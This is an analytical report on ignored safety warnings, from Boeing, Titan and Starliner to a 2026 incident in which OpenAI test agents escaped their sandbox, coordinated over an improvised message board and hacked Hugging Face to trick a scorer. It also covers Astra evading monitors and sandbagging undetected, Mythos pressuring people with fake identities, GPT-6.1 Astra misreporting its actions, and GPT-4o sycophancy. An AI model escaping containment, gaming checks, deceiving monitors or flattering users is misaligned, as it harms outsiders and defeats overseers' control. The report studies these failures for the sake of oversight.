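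In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether the failure of one sensor could set off MCAS. Boeing kept the single-sensor design, and in 2016 it made the system more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. Boeing had evidence against its assumptions that pilots could always correct a mistaken activation within four seconds and that a single faulty sensor could not trigger the system. As long as nobody examined them together, each assumption made it seem less serious if the other was wrong.

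Boeing also had a financial reason not to draw attention to MCAS. It was competing with Airbus and had promised airlines that pilots of the older 737 would need no simulator training for the new one. It had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if they did need it. Kroll and colleagues conclude that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around the new system.

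After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that, without a correction to MCAS, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of several decades. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash happened before the software was ready. The FAA had estimated the danger and accepted it for a limited time, which is closer to an open gamble than anything in the Challenger record.

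Boeing replied to the committee that it had learned hard lessons from the accidents and its own mistakes, that it had cooperated with the investigation, and that the redesigned aircraft had undergone intensive review. It had earlier defended its assumptions about pilots as standard in the industry. This defence has some force because regulators had accepted the four-second assumption for years, but it is weaker because Boeing's own test pilot had taken more than ten seconds. The committee's Democratic majority produced the report, so its judgments about blame deserve more caution than the Boeing documents it quotes.

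### Titan's director of marine operations

OceanGate's submersible Titan imploded in June 2023 on its way to the wreck of the Titanic. All five people on board died, including Stockton Rush, the company's chief executive. In January 2018, David Lochridge, then OceanGate's director of marine operations, had given the company a written inspection report. He objected that nobody had scanned the carbon-fibre hull for hidden flaws, and that the manufacturer had rated the viewport to only 1,300 metres, about a third of the wreck's depth. Rush and other managers met him to discuss the report, and OceanGate then dismissed him.

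Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that handles whistleblower retaliation complaints. OceanGate sued him, and he dropped his complaint when the two sides settled. In its 2025 report, the US Coast Guard called the disaster preventable and described a toxic workplace in which managers used the threat of dismissal to keep people from raising safety concerns. It also criticised OSHA's slow handling of the complaint as a missed opportunity for the government to intervene.

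Lochridge criticised Titan's first hull, which OceanGate replaced after finding a crack in it in 2019. His report therefore could not have identified the fatal flaw in the second hull, which imploded, but his objection to the lack of testing applied to that hull too. In 2022, after the second hull was fitted, people on board heard a loud bang as Titan returned to the surface, and the hull's sensors gave different readings afterwards. The Coast Guard concluded that OceanGate had failed to investigate this properly before it dived again.

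Lochridge's warning reached Rush undiluted by middle managers, and Rush did not need a better summary of it. Rush piloted the submersible himself, so he does not seem to have been risking other people's lives while protecting his own. In Bénabou's model, keeping a personal stake in a dangerous project is a sign of denial. A better internal reporting channel would have done little for Lochridge, since it would also have led to Rush. Only someone with the power to stop the dives against Rush's wishes could have made a difference.

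### Starliner's two decisions

Boeing's Starliner capsule first carried astronauts in June 2024, when it took Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station. NASA already had evidence of trouble with the capsule's thrusters, the small engines that steer it. Ten thrusters failed on an uncrewed test flight in 2019, after a timing error made them fire too much, and three failed on another in 2022 (NASASpaceflight, 2026). NASA's later investigation, quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them*, found that tests before the 2019 flight had shown the thrusters might get hotter than their approved limits. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving this problem.

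As Starliner approached the station, five thrusters failed and it could no longer move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA then had to decide whether the astronauts should come home in the same capsule.

Participants in the discussions told investigators about yelling in meetings and too little time to study the data. They found some presentations by NASA and Boeing managers so optimistic that they resembled lobbying, and one said arguing against them felt like "pushing a rock uphill". Some also thought NASA was being made to show that the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Lund had described the same reversal of the burden of proof in 1986.

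This time, the decision went above the programme's managers to an agency-level review, where NASA (2024) had said beforehand that staff could present formal dissents. On 24 August, NASA announced that Starliner would return without its crew because of "uncertainty and lack of expert concurrence", according to the statement reprinted in TechPlugged's *NASA Decides to Bring Starliner Spacecraft Back to Earth Without Crew*. In Live Science's *Boeing Starliner will return from space without a crew*, Steve Stich, who managed the programme for NASA, said he thought the agency would have chosen differently if it could have predicted the thrusters' behaviour accurately. NASA's leaders in 2024 treated inconclusive data as a reason not to put people on board, whereas Thiokol's managers had called their data inconclusive and recommended a launch.

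Starliner landed safely two weeks later, but another thruster failed on the way down, leaving only one to control movement in that direction. According to the investigators, losing that one too would have killed anyone on board. Even if every thruster had worked and the two astronauts' extra months in space had proved unnecessary, NASA's decision to keep them there would have been reasonable given what it knew in August.

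It was also an easier decision than most, because the astronauts were safe on the station and SpaceX's Dragon capsule could bring them home. NASA later admitted that wanting two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions. It had made people reluctant to give up on Starliner, but the policy of using two companies was also why NASA had Dragon as an alternative.

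The 2026 investigation, based partly on 66 interviews, found three root causes: NASA had supervised Boeing too loosely to understand the Starliner capsule, Boeing had done poor systems engineering, and the programme had accepted more risk because it wanted two successful companies. Schedule pressure had been almost constant. For 41 months of the five years before the crewed flight, the programme was within six months of a planned launch date. Witnesses believed that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched.

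NASA had not at first declared the flight a mishap, partly out of concern for the programme's reputation, although the cost was a hundred times the threshold for the most serious category. It now put the flight in that category, which also includes the losses of Challenger and Columbia. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, said that declaring a mishap soon after docking would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide about the crew's return. Boeing responded that it had made substantial progress on the technical problems and made cultural changes in line with the findings. NASASpaceflight noted that Boeing's statement did not address the criticism of leadership.

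### Where each warning stopped

The cases differ in whether the outcome depended most on noticing the danger, ranking it, reporting it or acting on it:

| Case | What someone knew | Decisive step | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Cold slowed the seals | Reporting failed: Marshall did not tell senior officials | Launch |
| Columbia | Foam often hit the shuttle | Ranking failed: staff treated it as maintenance | Keep flying, pursue no pictures |
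| Fukushima Daiichi | A tsunami could reach 15.7 m | Action failed: an executive asked for more study | Leave the defences unchanged |
| Onagawa | Great tsunamis had struck before | Action succeeded | Build at 14.8 m |
| Tokai Daini | A new assessment predicted higher waves | Action succeeded, though work was unfinished | Raise the wall |
| 737 MAX | A pilot took over ten seconds to respond | Reporting failed: Boeing did not tell the FAA | Keep one sensor |
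| Titan | Nobody had scanned the hull for flaws | Action failed: the company dismissed the critic | Keep diving |
| Starliner, launch | Thrusters might overheat | Ranking failed: NASA accepted the risk | Fly with a crew |
| Starliner, return | Five thrusters had failed | Action succeeded | Return empty |

Somebody noticed the danger in every case, partly because people choose to study accidents in which warnings were ignored. Assigning each failure to one step involves some judgment. The failure over Challenger's seals could equally count as one of ranking, because Marshall's managers had classed the damage as acceptable years before they kept the last warning to themselves. If they sincerely thought the problem minor, they had little reason to report it.

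When warnings succeeded, the person or body that took the danger seriously had authority, or access to someone who did, and a safer option with acceptable drawbacks was available. Some of the failures also had such an option. NASA could have waited for warmer weather to launch Challenger in 1986, and photographing Columbia's wing would have required few resources. Having such an option therefore seems to help but not to be enough.

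### What six chosen cases cannot show

These six cases, counting the three nuclear plants as one, are famous because something went badly wrong or nearly did, so they can't show how often organisations discount known hazards. If the 2011 earthquake had never happened, few people outside Japan would have heard of Onagawa, and some might have thought its high site was a waste of money.

The cases also cannot show which causes matter most. Schedule or cost pressure appears in nearly all the failures, but it may be just as common in projects that end well. If 90% of space missions ran under heavy schedule pressure and that pressure had no effect on safety, there would still be about a 59% chance that five randomly chosen failures all had it. To tell whether the pressure matters, a researcher would also have to look for it in missions that went well. The Challenger commission made this kind of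 comparison when it added flights without seal damage to its plot.

Starliner offers the closest comparison, because the same agency made two opposite decisions about the same capsule within a few months, but several things changed between those decisions. By August, five thrusters had visibly failed, the decision had moved to a higher level, and another spacecraft was available. If the thrusters had worked on the way up, the engineers who worried about overheating might have made the same arguments at the same review and been overruled.

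## The warnings before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Nobody had instructed them to do this. OpenAI's staff had noticed related behaviour three times in the previous six weeks, so the warnings can be traced one by one, as with those about Challenger's seals.

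The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and use security weaknesses in software. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them from helping with hacking. It relied for protection on a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, where it intended each agent to work alone.

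### Three signs in six weeks

The trouble began during training, before the test. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI explains that on 12 May an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. It left the note in an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had also used a weakness in the service to reach the internet. Staff then had several chances to respond:

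| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no action |
| 27 June | An alert about suspicious network activity, which they traced to an ExploitGym test | Advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert, which led them to a serious compromise of the package service | Took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed testing on 7 July |
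| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement, a day earlier, of a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A third alert, about OpenAI's own systems, and then credentials taken from Hugging Face | Stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

The agents were online again by 8 July, about a day after testing resumed, and they soon built a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. The alert that prompted OpenAI to investigate came on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

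After the second alert, responders knew that agents had taken control of the package service. But OpenAI writes that the message board, and the significance of the agents' communication, were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, eight days earlier.

OpenAI (2026) mentioned none of these signs in its first public statement. It described the test environment as highly isolated and said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The statement came only two days after the third alert, so staff may not yet have connected the earlier events. But anyone who relied on it would have concluded that nobody had known of the hazard.

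### What outside investigators examined

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

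Many of these agents had been trying to solve impossible tasks. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. OpenAI's results included these failures before the incident, but the company says it found the total in its later investigation. Nobody seems to have put the results together before then, which is different from dismissing a warning.

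The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July. Their remit did not cover the events in May or OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the claim that leaders did not know about the message board.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators took no payment, but they said some of their judgement calls were affected by worry that a harsh experience might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected to calling such a report independent. The objection applies more to the report's tone and emphasis than to its counts of agents and messages. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's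 call for a different kind of inquiry. Such an inquiry could compare what responders wrote on 27 June with what their leaders received.

### What two employees told executives

On 29 September, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the incident. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, carried by Business Standard, 2026). Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

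The exchange is well supported because the reporters saw the messages. The claim that nothing changed comes from two unnamed people, but it is consistent with OpenAI's account of the incident, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). According to that account, OpenAI already had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and used it on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests in which the incident happened.

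Switching off the filters lets a test measure everything a model can do, but monitoring the test would not have interfered with that, so the test's purpose does not explain this gap. The computing power that monitoring requires may be part of the explanation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the monitoring OpenAI has since introduced adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

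OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company takes all safety concerns seriously, has channels for reporting them and acts promptly on weaknesses that outside researchers find. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the Times article, reports that he also said the company needed to improve faster. Reporting channels would not have helped these two employees much, since their warning had already reached top executives.

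Executives had probably heard similar complaints before. Five people told reporters that staff had raised concerns about OpenAI's security before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). After years of such complaints without a disaster, executives might have given the next one less weight, even if it was better founded.

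### Why the tests continued

No single explanation fits all the dates. OpenAI says that important information did not reach the leaders who needed it. This fits the decision to resume testing on 7 July and resembles what Vaughan called structural secrecy. One team had seen agents communicating and going online, the on-call staff had seen them moving through the network, and the July responders had found that the agents controlled the package service. Executives had heard that monitoring was inadequate. If OpenAI's account is right, the leaders handling the July alert had only some of these facts.

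Even without knowing about the message board, the responders could have seen that something was badly wrong, because agents had seized control of a service that OpenAI had given them only for downloading software. The responders treated this mainly as a weakness in the service, which they repaired and reported to its developer before restarting the tests. NASA had responded similarly to the shuttle's foam problem in 1983, by repairing only the tiles. OpenAI's repair also happened to erase the message board, the most visible sign that the agents themselves were part of the problem.

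The advice of 27 June looks more like treating an anomaly as routine. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so an alert from such a test can look like a sign that the test is working. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and that explanation may have reassured them. OpenAI now writes that agents' misbehaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Airlines likewise failed to learn from near misses that did not fit a recognised category.

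Normalization of deviance, in Vaughan's sense, builds up over repeated decisions. OpenAI describes a single decision to continue, with no reasons given, so this is not yet an example of it. A log of similar alerts from May and June, with the reason for each decision, would show whether dismissing them had become a habit.

Schedule pressure best explains why the tests had so little monitoring, because executives gave speed as their reason when employees complained. The evidence that it affected later decisions is weaker. Testing resumed only two days after responders discovered the takeover, which suggests haste, but the model most responsible for the break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so no launch date depended on it directly. There is also no evidence that the on-call staff had a deadline in mind on 27 June.

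Whatever the reason, the delay probably made the hazard worse, because OpenAI was still training its models while the message board was in use. Damage to one shuttle's seals, by contrast, did not weaken the seals on the next. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for results they got by breaking out of their intended limits. Serious forms of unauthorised communication also rose sharply during one of the training runs behind the prototype. A response in late May might therefore have changed how the agents behaved, as well as closing the route they were using.

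### How much anyone could have foreseen

In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that with hindsight some of the early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". In the accompanying article, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". This is a much stronger admission, because almost any sign could have triggered a response.

It would be unfair to expect the team in May to have predicted the break-in, because they had seen an agent use the message board but had not seen hundreds of agents divide up an attack. Even Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote in an essay for Planned Obsolescence about what had surprised her. But stopping the test on 27 June did not require anyone to predict an attack on Hugging Face, because the test's safety depended on keeping the agents isolated, and responders had found them communicating and moving through the network.

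How unusual that finding was depends on how many similar findings there were. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. They included attempts to escape from sandboxes and avoid monitoring. Some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, many of the attempts failed, and most had caused no known harm. For example, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of a test it could not pass without escaping. At that rate, 200,000 such runs would produce 3,000 attempts.

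Suppose one alert in 1,000 from hacking tests comes before a break-in like this one. Staff who let the test continue after every alert would be right 999 times out of 1,000. Stopping the test each time would still be better if it prevented the break-in and the break-in did more harm than interrupting 1,000 tests. The alert of 27 June was also probably more serious than most, because responders had already confirmed that the activity was real.

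Hindsight also affects OpenAI's claims about its new safeguards. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But it improved its monitors' ability to detect the kinds of behaviour involved while investigating the incident. A monitor will tend to do well on a case its developers have studied, so the estimate is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different kind of attack. An earlier alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they already had one on 27 June, two weeks before the breach.

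### The pauses and the new rules

OpenAI stopped all work with the research prototype on 25 July. In August, it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The pause affected the latest models OpenAI intended to release and covered their reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August.

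OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites another reason for slowing down besides the break-in. Early evidence suggested that Astra, an upcoming model, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety framework. It is therefore unclear from the August pause how much the break-in alone would have changed. OpenAI also delayed Astra's release and later cancelled one version, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026).

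In September, after more of its agents' past activity became known, OpenAI announced another pause, this time in training its most capable models. According to Mills, the new disclosures included a breach of an Australian government website and the leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had added safeguards and improved the models' alignment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company's review had been slower than he would have liked.

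These pauses were expensive, so they are better evidence of a change in priorities than a statement would be. But they came after agents had harmed outsiders, and the earlier signs had led only to repairs. Outside pressure was also growing. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers involved in the investigation, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

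Under one new rule, which directly addresses the decision of 27 June, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, responders had established that the alert was real, so the rule would have called for a pause if the alert had counted as severe. The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which the managers did not do on the night before Challenger's launch.

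### Anthropic's incidents

In the weeks after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Sabin. The company had not known about this at the time, 凤凰网 reported. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos model had invented online identities to pressure people into approving malicious code, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls*. OpenAI's agents had mostly tried to deceive the test's automatic scorer rather than people.

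Anthropic said in mid-August that its most capable models would not require a pause if developers followed the safeguards it had set out, according to *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026). By early September, it had disclosed a temporary pause in some of its own training, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). If nobody at Anthropic had evidence beforehand that its models could get out of their tests, the company was unaware of that hazard rather than discounting it. OpenAI's position was different because a team there had seen agents online without permission about six weeks before the break-in.

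## Release decisions at AI companies

OpenAI paused its training only after its agents had broken into another company's systems. Internal risk analysis is more useful if it changes what a company releases before anyone gets hurt. Since 2025, AI companies have published enough about several releases for readers to check whether risk analysis changed them.

### From test results to a launch

Before a launch, staff run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. They compare some of the results with thresholds in the company's safety framework, the published rules that link measured dangers to required safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the threshold for a "Critical" rating in cybersecurity, the level above "High". A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many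 well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

Advisers then judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them. Anthropic's framework at that time gave the decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer".

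Because OpenAI set a threshold for hacking risk in advance, nobody has to convince a launch meeting that hacking matters once a model is rated Critical. Someone who finds a danger with no threshold still has to make that case. Companies also choose which dangers to include in their risk frameworks. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), OpenAI removed mass manipulation from its framework on 15 April 2025. Ten days later, it finished rolling out a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users.

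### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users too readily. The model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, using a score, or reward, for each answer. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

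The company checked the combined model in four ways:

- Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, measured its skill at mathematics, coding and conversation.
- Safety evaluations looked mostly for help that the model might give to malicious users. A bad result here could block a launch.
- Expert testers talked with the model to judge how it behaved, which staff informally called "vibe checks".
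- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model so that OpenAI could compare their reactions with other users'.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. But some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some worried about its tone and style, though none explicitly reported sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process measured it either. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the release process. Under OpenAI's public guidelines, its models were not supposed to be sycophantic.

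OpenAI had to decide whether testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the ChatGPT update. It released the update, citing users' positive reaction. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. According to Georgetown Law, one user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them.

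By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later described the launch as "the wrong call".

### Why the numbers won

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the launch. He writes that AI researchers spend their careers improving measurable scores, so relying on a qualitative judgment feels risky to them. It is easy to assume that so many measurements cover everything important.

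But hundreds of good scores are little evidence about sycophancy if none of the tests measures it. The A/B test was misleading because people tend to like flattery. Suppose that one update in ten is too flattering, and that these updates do well with users 95% of the time, compared with 70% for other updates. A good result then raises the chance that an update is too flattering from 10% to 13%. Suppose also that expert testers find something off in 60% of the flattering updates and 10% of the others, independently of the users' reactions. If they find something off in an update that did well with users, the chance rises to about 48%.

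The testers also bore the burden of proof, as Thiokol's engineers had on the night before Challenger's launch. Nobody had to show that the update was not sycophantic, and the testers could not quantify their concern, just as Boisjoly could not quantify his about the cold.

OpenAI may have had the information for a much clearer warning. Some researchers knew that sycophancy was a risk, and some testers thought this model seemed odd. If the testers had been checking whether the model agreed with them too much, they might have reported that instead of a vague unease. This resembles the experiments in which groups failed to combine facts that were each known to only one member.

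The importance of the testers' doubts is easier to see now than it was at the time. Lambert points out that odd behaviour is common in new models and hard to pin down. If testers found something off in half of all ordinary updates, their doubts in the example would raise the chance of excessive flattery only to about 15%. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year, and the testers' comments on those would show how unusual this warning was.

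Even a 15% chance would probably have justified a few more days of testing. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the changes to be so subtle, so a delay would have done little harm. The company discounted the hazard by not investigating some evidence of a problem when it could easily have done so.

Lambert reports that many respected people in the field thought the flattery was intentional and that OpenAI withdrew it only because of the backlash. He disagrees, because people who train models' behaviour at several companies told him they were not trying to keep users hooked. Their accounts are some evidence against a deliberate plan, but training a model on users' approval can produce flattery even if no one intends it.

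### When a company cannot rule out a danger

A month after the GPT-4o update, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could substantially help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But its tests could no longer rule this out, so it treated the model as if it had reached that threshold. It added automatic filters for dangerous questions about such weapons and tightened security against theft of the model. The filters covered a narrow range of subjects, so most customers would hardly notice them.

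This standard puts the burden of proof on the people who want to launch. If the tests are inconclusive, the company adds the safeguards, much as NASA brought Starliner home without its crew because it was uncertain about the thrusters.

OpenAI used the same standard for its model Astra in August 2026. After a few days of tests and hearing the opinions of experts, staff concluded on 6 August that they could not rule out Critical hacking ability, and the company announced this the next day. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading company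 slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

Companies have more reason to be cautious about releases they can't take back. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, about a week before its planned launch. Sam Altman said the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). He also said the company cannot retract a model's weights once people have copied them, according to OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). By contrast, OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update in a day. It released the open-weight model that August.

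A company can also release a dangerous model to only a few customers. According to MacRumors (2026), Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to selected companies, including Apple, because the model could exploit security flaws as well as find them. These companies can use it to repair their own software before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic gives up less than it would by cancelling the release, because it still gets customers and experience with the model. But this approach lets a private company decide who gets a powerful tool. The French company Mistral, which publishes its models' weights, objects to a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone else.

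### Releasing a model rated "Critical"

By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a test of attacks that exploit known flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that it might have seen some answers during training. Staff therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in software that runs code from web pages. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also had it attack a well-protected browser, and it built a web page that could run commands on the computer of anyone who opened it.

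A manager can argue about what "slightly off" means, but hardly about a web page that takes over a computer. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first public warning, on several conditions:

- Customers could not use its most advanced hacking abilities, which OpenAI initially limited to a small group of testers.
- OpenAI trained the model to refuse more requests for help with attacks. It refused 91.5% of the requests in a test designed to get around its restrictions, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.
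- Automatic monitors checked the model's reasoning and actions whenever it used tools, and could stop it.
- The model had to stay within its instructions more reliably than Sol. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

OpenAI first released the ordinary version of GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations. The company planned to offer it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

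The refusal rate is a large improvement, but a persistent attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting past the model's refusals, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also relies on separate filters and on finding and stopping abusive users. It judged that all these safeguards together "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

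OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal misconduct there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past them. This weakened the case for release, because monitoring was one of the conditions of release and passing a test is less reassuring if a model can hide how it approached the test.

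OpenAI released Astra anyway, because it had evaded the monitors mainly when told to and broke fewer rules overall than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, the monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for Sol. OpenAI published the finding and its reasons, so this was closer to openly accepting a risk than to hiding one. But the decision depended on a comparison with Sol, which was an undemanding standard because Sol had helped to break into Hugging Face.

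### GPT-6.1 Astra and the promise of 2025

OpenAI planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but cancelled the release on 28 September. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, but did poorly on alignment tests, which measure whether a model does what people want. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026). The cancellation came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, according to *OpenAI Cancels New Model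 Release Over Safety Concerns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

The decision is the best public evidence of whether OpenAI kept the promises it made after the GPT-4o update. At the time, its tests for deception mostly tracked progress and did not block launches. OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to stop a launch. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and publish the known limitations of each update. In July 2025, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone to verify them independently.

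By September 2026, OpenAI required a model to pass alignment tests before its own staff could use it, and it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly for deception. Bad behaviour can now block a launch. OpenAI had also promised to block launches because of qualitative signals, even when the measurements looked good. The cancellation does not show whether OpenAI will keep that promise, because GPT-6.1 Astra's scores were bad. A better test would be whether OpenAI blocks a model that has excellent scores but that a few testers found strange.

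The cancellation was also a smaller setback than it might seem, because customers already had a new model, GPT-6 Astra, which had been available for less than four weeks. On 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter safeguards against hacking, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). Customers may therefore have experienced the cancellation as a short delay.

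OpenAI still expanded the use of its existing model. On 29 September, the day after the cancellation, OpenAI (2026) updated the system card for GPT-6 Astra to cover "dots", a set of always-on agents that run on that model. The two decisions are consistent, because GPT-6 Astra had stayed within its instructions better than GPT-6.1 Astra. However, an agent that works all day has more chances to exceed its instructions than one that answers an occasional request, so a company can increase a risk without releasing a new model.

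### What the changed decisions have in common

GPT-6 Astra appears twice in this table because OpenAI's findings about hacking and monitoring had different effects on its release:

| Outcome | Case | What the company knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | It was harder to monitor than its predecessor |
| Safeguards added | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Tests could not rule out help with weapons |
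| Access restricted | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | It could find and exploit security flaws |
| Delayed | OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | High-risk areas needed more tests |
| Delayed, safeguards added, access restricted | GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | It might reach, and then did reach, the Critical threshold for hacking |
| Cancelled | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | It was more deceptive and exceeded its instructions |
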